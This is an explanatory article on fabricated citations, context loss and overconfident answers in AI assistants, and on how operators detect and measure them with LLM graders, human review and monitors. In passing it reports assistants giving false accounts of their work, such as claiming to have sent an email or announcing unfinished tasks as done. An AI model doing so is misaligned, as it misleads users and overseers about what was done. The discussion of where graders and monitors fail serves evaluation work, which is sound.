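# Fabricated citations, context loss and overconfident answers in AI assistants: finding, measuring and reducing them

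## The parts of an assistant product and the three failures

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, summarise documents and draft text in conversation with a user. The core of each is a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. The assistant product is the whole service, which also includes standing instructions, search and other tools, a store of remembered facts, a component that chooses which model handles a request, and the on-screen interface.

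These products have three recurring failures: they cite sources that do not exist or do not support the claim, they lose track of what the user said earlier, and they state wrong answers with confidence. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated citations and overconfident answers among the errors to expect, and adds that "Confidence isn't reliability". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns of quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact.

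### One message on its way through the product

An invented conversation will show the route. A student is writing an essay on later school start times. In her first message she mentions that her teacher accepts only studies of teenagers, published since 2015. She pastes in several long articles and works on the outline for an hour. Then she writes: "I need one more study for the part about grades. And what year did the Norwick schools switch to the later start?" (Norwick is invented too.)

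The product puts a system prompt in front of her question. This is text from the company that the model reads before anything the user typed. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Some of the instructions in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) apply directly to her question. They tell the model to say so when it cannot verify a web address, figure, name or fact, and to admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for giving one.

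The published prompt leaves out some of Claude's instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports asking Claude about a rule he could not find there and getting a description of further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats, web search and citations. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that chats with web search turned on use versions of the prompt that it does not publish.

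A system prompt can leave something out, become outdated, or conflict with another instruction. Outdated information matters most where the prompt is the model's only source. Willison quotes a notice in the Claude Opus 5 prompt about export controls, which post-dated the model's training data. If such a notice is out of date and no search runs, the answer will be out of date too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, describes training models to prioritize system messages first, then outside developers' messages, then the user's. A careless instruction from the company can therefore override the student's sensible request.

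The next part is the conversation history. The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the product sends the earlier conversation again with each new message. All of it has to fit into the context window, the text a model can read at once when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the system prompt, every message, documents, images, tool definitions and results, and the reply itself. When the window fills up, a chat interface can drop the oldest text first, which here is the student's condition about teenagers. The product can instead use compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary that may leave out her condition. Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, even when nothing has been removed.

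Stored memory covers what the user said in other conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved items, custom instructions, files and connected apps, but it does not keep every detail, and the product selects what seems relevant. So the assistant may not use the teacher's rule that the student explained last week. Claude has a separate memory for each project, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so a rule she gave in one project will not be remembered in another.

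Memory also fails by keeping too much. At both companies, a saved item can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. ChatGPT can use memory to word a web search, so an outdated item can distort the search even when the results look current. The sources listed under a personalised reply can help trace such errors, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

The router then decides which model, tool or person handles the request, and how long a model reasons before it answers (its effort level). At GPT-5's launch, according to OpenAI, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once a user reached the usage limit. The student's question looks easy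 because it asks only for a reference and a date, so a router could well send it to the fast model without a search. An operator who sees good answers in the morning and poor ones at night may be seeing answers from two different models.

If search does run, the product puts the results into the context window for the model to read. Some pages are inaccessible because of paywalls, technical problems or a site owner's settings, and some accessible pages contain false information. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that even when a bibliographic database returns good results, a model connected to it can corrupt the details while processing them.

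### How the model writes the reply

At this point the model starts to produce text, one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the incomplete sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model's early predictions are close to random. After each one, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, and over millions of sentences the predictions improve. To write a reply, the model again computes which tokens are likely to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Several tokens may fit, as "right", "around" and "back" do in the example, and the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

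OpenAI says the weights hold patterns and no copies of the training texts, so the model has nothing to look up unless a tool has put a document into the context window. When the student asks for a study, the model is likely to begin with a surname common in the field. It may then add a second surname, a year, a title with "school start" or "grades" in it, a journal and a volume number. Each piece is probable given the pieces before it, but the process never checks whether the paper exists.

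*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated citations that combine real-sounding surnames into author lists belonging to no paper, pair respectable journals with titles they never published, or use near-paraphrases of real titles. The DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly work, may be correctly formatted but invalid. Each field looks correct by itself, so you can't detect the fabrication by glancing at the formatting.

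The same process gets spelling right almost every time because spelling follows consistent patterns, which a model can learn from enough text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares learning rare, arbitrary facts, which follow no such patterns, to working out a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no program can do because the photograph doesn't contain the answer. The year in which the Norwick schools changed their timetable is a fact of this kind. If the training text mentioned it once or never, 2014 and 2016 fit the sentence equally well, and the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Later stages of training ought to remove such errors, but common ways of scoring models reward guessing.

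An assistant's tone comes from the same process as its facts. Reference works state dates without hedging, so the assistant is likely to do the same, whether or not the date is right. The words "I checked" in a reply are weak evidence that it looked anything up. Anthropic's *Claude is producing links that don't work* acknowledges that Claude sometimes claims to have sent an email when it has no access to email. The product's own record that a search ran, or a link to a page that search returned, is better evidence, but someone still has to open the page. Users may be slow to do that. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make false output credible, though this idea still needs empirical testing.

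### Three failures in one reply

In the invented conversation, the student then receives this answer: "The Norwick schools switched in 2014. For grades, see Ferrant and Oduya (2011), 'Later Classes and Course Results among Adult Learners', Journal of School Timetabling." In the example, the schools switched in 2016, and neither the article nor the journal exists. Even if the article were real, the student couldn't use it, because it is about adults and is four years too old.

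The invented article and the wrong year are both usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible statements by a model that are false or have no basis in its sources. Researchers do not agree on how broadly to use the term. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving it for confident errors and counting "I don't know" and hedged answers separately, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. They are right about the danger, but the wider sense is more useful for someone running a product. A made-up reference wastes the student's afternoon even if "I believe" precedes it, and confidence can be named and measured separately.

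The remedy for a bad citation depends on what is wrong with it. The student got a fabricated citation, a reference to a work, case or page that does not exist. If the reply had named a real study but given the wrong year, author or DOI, that would be a corrupted citation, and she could probably still find the study. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real ones with wrong details. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with computing dissertations, adds real papers that are cited with correct details but do not say what the writer claims. Checking the details cannot expose this last kind of error, so a person or a program has to read the paper.

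Some references are hard to assign to just one of these types. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes references that pair a nonexistent title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. These references are fabricated even though their links work.

Context loss is the failure to use information the user gave earlier. The student's condition about teenagers may have dropped out of the context window, or it may still be there but unused. She can't tell which, because the reply looks the same either way. The operator needs to know, because a reminder to "follow all earlier conditions" can help only if the condition is still in the window.

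To a user, overconfidence looks like the flat "2014", a wrong answer stated as certain. Strictly, an assistant is overconfident when the confidence it expresses across many answers exceeds the share that are right. An assistant that gets eighty of a hundred answers right is overconfident if it states them all as fact, but not if it gives each one as "80% likely". Another option for the Norwick date was abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. The product could have said "I don't know", for example, and perhaps offered to search.

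Assistants fail in other ways as well, which a reading of live conversations brings out.

### Faults of the model and faults of the product

Each part of that reply could have more than one cause.

| What the student sees | Possible fault of the model | Possible fault of the product |
|---|---|---|
| A study that does not exist | It writes a likely-looking reference with no source in front of it | Search did not run, or the system prompt demands references without supplying any |
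| Her condition ignored | It overlooks text that is in the window | The product dropped the text, or the summary left it out |
| A wrong year stated as fact | It guesses where it should abstain | The router chose a weaker model, or a prompt line discourages caveats |

Anthropic had to separate causes like these in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the interface appear frozen. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier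 steps, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. On April 16, the company added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of replies, which combined with other prompt changes to make the code Claude wrote worse.

To users, the three faults looked like the model getting worse. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, fixed the bug and removed the line. Retraining the model would have solved none of the three problems. Finding the causes was harder. The changes reached different users on different dates, Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the bug took over a week to track down. Developers who used the models directly, without the product around them, were not affected, which is a useful clue for anyone with a similar problem. This is the company's own account, but it is specific and not very flattering.

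A company can address a fault in the model by switching models, training the model further, or working around the weakness. Many companies run an assistant on a model they cannot retrain, so they are left with a workaround. It may do less than they hope, since OpenAI observes that system prompts are easy to change but affect output less than training does. If the fault is in the product, the company needs to repair the code, the settings or the text. A stronger model may not help at all, because it still can't use text it never receives. The sensible first step is to inspect the exact text the model received before the bad reply.

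An operator can address these failures mainly through prompting, routing and evaluation. Prompting changes the instructions and text the model receives. For example, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to have Claude first extract exact quotes from a document, then base its analysis only on them. Routing sends a request to whatever can handle it best, whether a stronger model, a search tool or a person. Evaluation measures how often each failure occurs, so the operator can tell whether a change helped.

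Evaluation needs far more judgements than people can make by hand, so LLM graders, which are language models that judge another model's answers or conversations, make many of them. To test GPT-5 on open-ended questions, OpenAI had its earlier model o3 list the factual claims in each response. Other instances of o3 with a browsing tool then marked each claim true, false or unsure. A grader writes its verdicts token by token like any other language model, so it can be confidently wrong about another model's errors. OpenAI checked a similar grader, used on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, by having people judge the claims independently and comparing their verdicts with the grader's.

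## Finding failures in live conversations

Suppose the student pastes the invented reference into her essay and closes the window. The operator's logs then hold a question, an answer and no complaint, as they would if the reply had been good. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model annotate 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations. It marked 63% of them as containing a failure, and 79% of those were invisible failures, in which the user, like this student, gave no sign that anything was wrong.

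An operator who waits for complaints will miss most failures, so people or models have to read the conversations. The operator first draws a sample and removes personal details. A model tags what happens in each turn, then classifies the whole conversation. People check some of the model's labels, and the operator uses both the labels and the checks to estimate a failure rate. Confirmed failures go to whoever can fix the cause.

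### Drawing the sample

Searching conversation logs for known kinds of failure finds few of them. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested seven search systems on 507,729 conversations from 2025, using 40 descriptions of failures. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats whose users got free access in return for letting researchers release their de-identified conversations. The best system put only 23% of the matching conversations in its first 100 results. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, put 83% of them in its first 100 when it read and ranked a pool that was certain to contain them. That pool held only a few hundred conversations, which made the task easier, but the result shows that a model can recognise these failures when it reads the conversation. Search systems have little text to match because users rarely state the failure outright, for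 example by writing "you have just broken my formatting rule".

So the operator needs a random sample and a model that reads every conversation in it. A small model can make the first pass. To build their benchmark, Tchuindjo and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-nano over the whole collection, and it flagged 14,743 conversations, or 2.9%, far below the other study's 63%. The conversations were newer and the model was weaker. The two studies also defined failure differently, and failure rates are comparable only if the definitions match.

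The conversations an operator excludes also affect what the failure rate means. Potts and Sudhof started with 1,039,785 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and kept the English ones. They removed immediate refusals and anything WildChat had labeled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest. A product with many hostile users would get a different rate.

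Staff testing can distort a sample too. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that college teachers had configured. Nearly half came from the teachers and their colleagues trying the bots out, so the paper analyzes failures only in the 900 conversations from intended users, mostly students. Five bots accounted for 56.4% of those 900, so an overall failure rate mostly describes those five.

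Operators should remove personal details before any outside reviewer or model reads the text. Liu and colleagues replaced them with placeholders in both the transcripts and the teachers' system prompts, which are easy to forget. Course details can still identify a person, so the dataset will be available only under an agreement that forbids re-identification. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a maternal-health assistant in India whose operator shared only de-identified data with the university researchers working on it.

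The grader should not see information that could bias its verdict on a conversation. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a round-the-clock inspection of a food-delivery company's customer-service assistant. Each run first fixes the set of conversations so that the total can't change later. The grader sees the dialogue, the tool results, the state of the order and the policy that applied, but not the model's name, the experiment it belonged to or any earlier quality score. A grader that saw those withheld details could repeat an old verdict, or mark down the version with the worse reputation, without judging the reply.

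### Tagging turns and classifying conversations

Potts and Sudhof first gave plain transcripts to two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. The two models gave the same answer 86% of the time, but annotators who mostly choose the same common answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, on a scale where 0 means annotators agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

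They then split the job into two steps. First, three models (the same two plus Claude Sonnet 4.6) went through each conversation turn by turn and tagged it with any of 63 signals. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as contradicting itself or hedging, and 13 concerned the user, such as repeating a request or expressing frustration. An annotator then made the final classification using only a short report of which signals the three models had found and where they disagreed, without seeing the conversation. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84. Adding the transcript to the report lowered kappa to 0.77.

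Part of that gain comes from the design, because both annotators worked from the same report and had less to disagree about. Models still disagreed one stage earlier, where kappa between them was only 0.49 for the tag "factual error", 0.46 for "false confidence" and 0.20 for unstated assumptions. The published figures also compare models with each other, not with people, so they measure consistency, which can be high even when models make the same mistakes. Potts and Sudhof accept some of this because they were looking for broad patterns, not verdicts on single conversations. An operator who wants to act on single conversations needs stronger evidence, though the tags help by letting a reviewer go straight to the turn where a model found a contradiction.

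A failure is visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the assistant, complaining or asking again, and invisible otherwise. In a mixed conversation, the user catches one problem and misses another. Of the 62,557 failed conversations, 49,368 (79%) were invisible, 7,632 (12%) visible and 5,557 (9%) mixed.

### Failures beyond the main three

Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures that users did not react to into eight types. One conversation can have several.

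| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| The walkaway | The conversation stops with the user's need unmet, and the user doesn't say why |
| The silent mismatch | The assistant gives a competent answer to a different question, and neither side notices |
| The confidence trap | The assistant states something wrong as certain, and the user accepts it |
| The drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal, suddenly or over several turns |
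| The death spiral | The user keeps correcting or asking again and keeps getting much the same reply |
| The contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| The partial recovery | The assistant corrects a problem, but the user still doesn't get everything they came for |
| The mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet and none of the other types explains it |

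The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were the most common types of failure, and each outnumbered all the visible failures combined. Only ten conversations in the sample were mystery failures.

The confidence trap is the same as overconfidence, and it often includes fabricated citations because the assistant supports its inventions with real-sounding sources. The drift and the death spiral overlap with context loss because the assistant doesn't use a requirement or correction the user has stated. The contradiction unravel often accompanied the confidence trap. For example, an assistant might confidently tell the student that the Norwick schools switched in 2014, then say with equal confidence ten minutes later that they switched in 2016.

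The silent mismatch is a separate problem because fact-checking can miss it. If the student asks for a study about grades and gets a sound explanation of how sleep affects memory, every sentence may be true, but she still doesn't have the study she asked for. Two of the signal tags cover similar problems. One marks unstated assumptions, where the assistant fills a gap in the request without mentioning it. The other marks replies that do more than the user asked, such as rewriting a whole essay when she wanted one sentence fixed.

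WildChat records only what the user and ChatGPT wrote, so it can't be used to check whether an assistant followed its operator's instructions. Liu and colleagues had each teacher's system prompt, so they could check this. They used 29 codes in four groups: faulty content, breakdowns in the flow of the conversation, misreading the student, and poor teaching. The most common failure was skipping a step that the teacher's prompt required, such as a closing summary, which occurred in 53.8% of conversations, compared with 10.1% for incorrect content. In 33.4% of conversations, the bot didn't explain at the start what it could do. In 27.1% it gave the student too much material at once, in 21.1% it asked several questions in one message and lost most of the answers, and in 16.6% it did something the prompt explicitly forbade. An operator who checks only facts would miss most of these failures. When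 the researchers exported the data in 2026, most of the bots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but the earliest conversations date from February 2025 and probably came from older models.

### How far the 79% holds

The 63% failure rate is out of date because it comes from the original conversations, which used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with one message and one reply each, and had GPT-4.1 and the three models that had done the tagging answer the same messages. The failure rate was 41.7% for the old replies and under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the same three types were still the most common.

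The tags suggest that the kinds of problems are changing. Between the old replies and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, wandering off topic fell from 3.7% to zero and unstated assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, while doing more than was asked rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. The evidence for that increase is weak, because the models that did the tagging agreed on it only slightly more than they would by chance (kappa 0.10).

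The drop in failures is large enough to believe, but the finding that failures remain invisible is much weaker, because the rerun had no users who could object to the new replies. The original figure has a similar problem. In 63% of the 100,000 conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share drops to 50%, which is the better starting estimate for a product whose users tend to stay and talk. The rerun also can't show whether newer models still drift, loop or contradict themselves over a long conversation, and it tested models with only a one-line system prompt and no search or memory.

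Some of the walkaways were probably not failures, since people also stop typing when they have what they need. Two models reading the plain transcripts agreed on this label only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. Kappa reached 0.81 only when both worked from the shared report of signals. The most common type of invisible failure is therefore also the hardest to establish from a transcript. An operator can get better evidence by asking a small random group of users a day later whether the answer gave them what they needed.

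Claude Opus 4.6, the annotator, was far stronger than the models in the original conversations, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that this may explain part of their success. In the rerun, it was not far stronger than the models it graded, and some of the replies were its own. A model that would give a wrong date itself is likely to accept that date when grading, so the "under 10%" figure may well be too low, particularly for confident factual errors.

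### Having people check the grader

A small team could run the check that Liu and colleagues used. Two of the researchers independently coded 45 randomly chosen conversations, with a kappa of 0.71, then discussed their disagreements to settle them and sharpen the definitions. They wrote a grading prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using ten other conversations as examples. The grader's labels had a kappa of 0.85 against the agreed human labels for the 45, and the researchers then used it to label the rest. The sample is too small to show whether the grader recognises rarer failures, since one that occurs in 5.7% of conversations will turn up in only two or three of the 45. The researchers had also refined the definitions on those same conversations, so a fresh set would be a fairer test.

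Human review also shows what a grader rewards. An early grader for the maternal-health assistant agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down replies that admitted "I don't know", favoured fluent but unsupported claims, and treated guidelines specific to India as errors. Tuning a product to that grader's scores would make overconfidence worse. Agreement improved substantially when Jha and colleagues gave the grader the passages the assistant had retrieved and told it to judge whether they supported the claims, instead of relying on its own knowledge. Agreement was still modest when experts reviewed 59 replies. On correctness, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.31 between the grader and the experts, and only 0.45 among the experts themselves.

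A grader can do far worse on live traffic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the built-in grader of an assistant that handles transactions. In one batch, the grader caught 2 of the 9 problem patterns that people found. In a batch of 100 rounds, it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Its instructions covered intent, brand voice and personalisation, so they may not have covered many of the defects.

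*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows one assistant system through a series of incidents that raised no alarm. Its 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. A person using the product as a user would found the most failures. The team turned this into a weekly half-hour session with no coding allowed, which continued to find more than the tests did. The paper admits that the comparison is partly circular, because the collection consists of incidents the tests had missed. A daily LLM grader also found real problems, including a fabrication, but a fault in how it sampled text made it report a complete reply as cut off. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, lists ten silent failures of a later grader during its development, including one in which it contaminated its own evidence file.

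Reviewers have limited time, so it matters which conversations they read. Jiang and colleagues select conversations for close inspection from three groups: those that look worst, those near the threshold of suspicion, and some with low scores or from rare situations. Reading only the worst-looking ones would keep finding the kinds of failure the grader already catches. However, a second model does the reviewing in their system, and they have not yet reported how its verdicts compare with human ones. An operator who copies the sampling plan should therefore have people read at least some conversations from each group.

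### From flags to a failure rate

An example shows why the human check is necessary. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 conversations (8%) contain a failure, and that the grader flags 80% of the failed conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the sound ones (its specificity). It catches 640 failures and misses 160, but it also flags 460 of the 9,200 sound conversations. Reviewers therefore receive 1,100 flagged conversations, of which 640, or 58%, are real failures.

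So more than four in ten flags are false, even though the grader is right about 95% of sound conversations. There are simply many more sound conversations to be wrong about. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions, per 10,000 conversations | Flagged | Real failures among them | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% fail, sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 1,100 | 640 (58%) | 160 |
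| Specificity 99% instead | 732 | 640 (87%) | 160 |
| Only 2% fail | 650 | 160 (25%) | 40 |
| Sensitivity 22% | 636 | 176 (28%) | 624 |

As a product improves, a growing share of the flags will be false, and reviewers may start to ignore them. Raising specificity helps most with this. The last row uses the 2-in-9 catch rate from *Catching One in Five*, which is only a rough guide because it counts patterns, not conversations. With the poor grader, the share of flagged conversations falls from 11% to 6.4%, so an operator who tracks only that share would conclude that the product had improved.

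None of the easily available numbers is the failure rate. In the first row the grader flags 11%, reviewers confirm 6.4%, and the truth is 8%. Jiang and colleagues report the confirmed share of all conversations in the frozen set and describe it as a lower bound, because it leaves out every failure that the inspection never picked up. If the operator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the way the flags arise:

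flagged share = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

which here is (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.08.

Estimating sensitivity requires reading a sample of the conversations that the grader passed. In the example, 8,900 unflagged conversations contain 160 failures, or 1.8%. Reviewers who read a random 500 of them would find about nine failures. Allowing for chance, that result would be consistent with roughly 70 to 300 missed failures among the 8,900.

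Searching for complaints would find far fewer failures. Applying the shares from Potts and Sudhof to the 800 failures gives 96 visible, 72 mixed and 632 invisible ones. A perfect detector of complaints and corrections would find at most 168 of these conversations, against 640 for the grader, and would miss some of the problems in the 72 mixed ones. If the 50% figure for longer conversations applied, the detector could find about 400, which is much closer to the grader's total. The 640 is optimistic, though, because it assumes that a model can spot the failures users miss as easily as the others.

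Thumbs-down buttons catch even fewer, because many people who object in the chat never press one. If one in ten did, the 168 would fall to about 17. Jiang and colleagues had a similar shortage of star ratings. Their final model scored 1.73 percentage points higher than its rival on satisfaction, but they had too few ratings to distinguish this from chance.

The people who complain are also not typical. In WildChat, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. A wrong date in an essay is easier to miss because it produces no error message. Complaints are still worth reading because they are easy to collect and the user has already done the checking. But a test set built only from complaints would leave out the failures that users miss, which may be more harmful.

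### Sending confirmed cases back

After confirming a failure, the operator still has to work out what to repair. Jiang and colleagues begin with a record of what the user wanted, what the assistant did and promised, and which rule it broke. An independent reviewer model then marks the case as bad, expected behaviour or inconclusive. For each bad case, the system looks for the cause among the model, the written policy or prompt, the tools and router, the grader, and the infrastructure. Where possible, it replays the conversation and changes one of these at a time. Only model faults become training material. A badly worded refund policy, for example, goes to the people who maintain it, because training on that case would teach the model to work around a rule that someone should rewrite.

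Over five rounds of this, the confirmed failure rate of the company's own model fell from 6.42% to 1.97% on a fixed set of 559 simulated conversations. GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace, had a rate of 4.60%. The test cases were separate from the training cases, but the same inspection procedure produced the training material and scored the test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that procedure tends to flag.

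An operator who can't retrain the model can still fix many of its failures. Liu and colleagues built a wrapper around each teacher's bot to address the six failures that occurred in more than 10% of conversations, leaving the teacher's prompt unchanged. The wrapper gives the bot a short instruction for each failure, such as to ask for only one thing per message, and makes it introduce itself. Before the first conversation, the model also uses the teacher's prompt to list what the student has to do, with a supporting quotation from the prompt for each item. The wrapper includes this list with every later message.

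The researchers then paid 200 college students to play the intended user of one of ten bots for at least three minutes, half with the wrapper and half without. The average number of target failures per conversation fell from 1.406 to 0.489, a reduction of 65.2%. The effect varied widely:

| Target failure | Original bot | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gives too much at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
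| Asks several questions in one message | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Does something the prompt forbids | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| States incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Doesn't explain its role | 6.9% | 0.9% |

Instructions about the form of a message worked very well. Skipping a step, the most frequent failure, was the hardest to reduce, perhaps because the bot has to keep track of a whole procedure instead of checking the message it is about to send. Bots gave away the full answer too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%, although the repair did not target this failure. The increase seems to have come from instructions to ask fewer questions. Since a repair can make other failures more common, it is worth counting all 29 codes afterwards and not only the six it was aimed at.

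Random assignment makes the comparison stronger than a simple before-and-after one, and the result suggests that reading live conversations can lead to a useful fix. But the students were role-playing, and the study did not measure whether anyone learned more. The same LLM grader scored both groups, using the definitions that the wrapper was written to satisfy. In the published implementation, the bots were given only the names of their attached files, so the fall in incorrect content is weak evidence of how the wrapper would affect a bot that can read its own syllabus. The researchers tested the wrapper only as a whole, and nobody yet knows which parts matter.

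### Alerts during the conversation

All of this happens after the user has gone. An alert during the conversation could bring in a person or a stronger model while the conversation can still be rescued, but most of a failing conversation looks ordinary. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three models rate every turn of failed conversations in five datasets for its relevance to the failure. The models rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. Human ratings of 50 conversations showed the same pattern. An early alert is therefore partly a guess, and making it more reliable means waiting until late in the conversation.

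Baidya and colleagues built a small monitor that lets the operator set how much accuracy to give up for an earlier warning. It learns from past conversations for which only the final outcome is known, so nobody has to label individual turns. One part estimates the risk from the conversation so far, and another learns which single turns tend to matter. The monitor combines the two after each turn and either raises an alert or waits.

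On a customer-support dataset, the small monitor's best accuracy, ignoring timing, was 87.4%, practically the same as the 87.2% of the best large model given the same task. But the monitor raised alerts earlier at a given accuracy and was much cheaper. It cost less than a thousandth of a cent per turn, while GPT-5.2 cost about two cents.

Small detectors can beat large models on a narrow task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies assistants that announce a task as done when it isn't. When detectors could flag at most 5% of cases, a simple word-frequency classifier caught 51% of the false announcements, and the strongest LLM grader caught 6%.

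Many companies log a conversation that ends quietly as a success, which is a problem for monitors trained on outcomes. If the student's made-up reference was logged this way, a monitor trained on the logs will learn to let similar replies through. Alerts from such a monitor suit failures that leave traces in the conversation, such as loops, repeated requests and unfinished tasks. Catching a confident error requires comparing the claim with a source.

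## Judging which failures do most harm

Reading live conversations leaves an operator with a list of confirmed failures and usually too few people to fix them all. Frequency is the easiest way to order the list, because the operator already has the counts. But a common failure that users spot at once may do less damage than a rare one that ends up in a court filing. A better ranking uses three factors:

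expected harm = frequency × chance that nobody catches the error in time × cost if nobody does

Catching an error "in time" means catching it before someone acts on the answer. A judge who discovers an invented case catches it too late, because a lawyer has already relied on it.

### Working the rule

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a general-purpose assistant, per 10,000 conversations.

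| Failure | Conversations affected | Chance nobody catches it in time | Cost of each uncaught error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a condition the user gave earlier | 400 | 25% | $4 | $400 |
| States a wrong fact as certain | 120 | 80% | $15 | $1,440 |
| Cites a work that does not exist | 20 | 50% | $100 | $1,000 |

The ignored condition is by far the most frequent failure but ranks last, because most users notice it and the rest lose little. In a law firm, an invented citation might cost $3,000 instead of $100. Invented citations would then cost $30,000 in total and rank first, despite still being the rarest of the three failures.

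The rule assigns no cost to errors that users catch, but correcting them takes time. If each of the 300 users who notice the ignored condition loses $2 worth of time repeating it, that failure's total rises to $1,000, about the same as the total for the citations. An operator whose users often complain about repeating themselves should include this cost.

Averages cause a different problem when the most harmful errors are also the ones people miss. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a medicine should have separate rows in the table, even though both are wrong facts stated as certain. It makes more sense to rank each failure separately for each use of the product. Some harms, such as an injury, have no price that everyone would accept, and an operator should probably deal with those first, whatever the table shows.

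Conversation reviews show how often failures occur. The share of failures that users don't react to also gives a first guess at how often errors go uncaught, but an editor or a colleague may still catch them later. Science and the courts offer better evidence of what happens after the chat ends.

### Invented references in science

Anyone can look up whether the sources cited in a scientific paper exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

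Their program extracted the title of each cited work and looked for a similar title in two large bibliographic databases. Among the references without a match, a language model removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. The program then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and counted those it still could not match as unmatched.

An unmatched reference may still be real, for example because it comes from an obscure journal or because the program misread its title. Such cases existed long before ChatGPT, and the unmatched rate stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

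Suppose, with invented figures, that 1.0% of references were unmatched before language models and 1.4% are now. Of 100,000 new references, 1,400 have no match. About 1,000 of those would be expected without language models, so an estimated 400 are hallucinated. The calculation doesn't show which 400, and any one unmatched reference has only a 29% chance of being hallucinated, which is far too low to accuse the author who cited it. Judging a single reference still requires looking for the cited work.

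By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August figure, and its count appears to be scaled up from a 10% sample of its papers.

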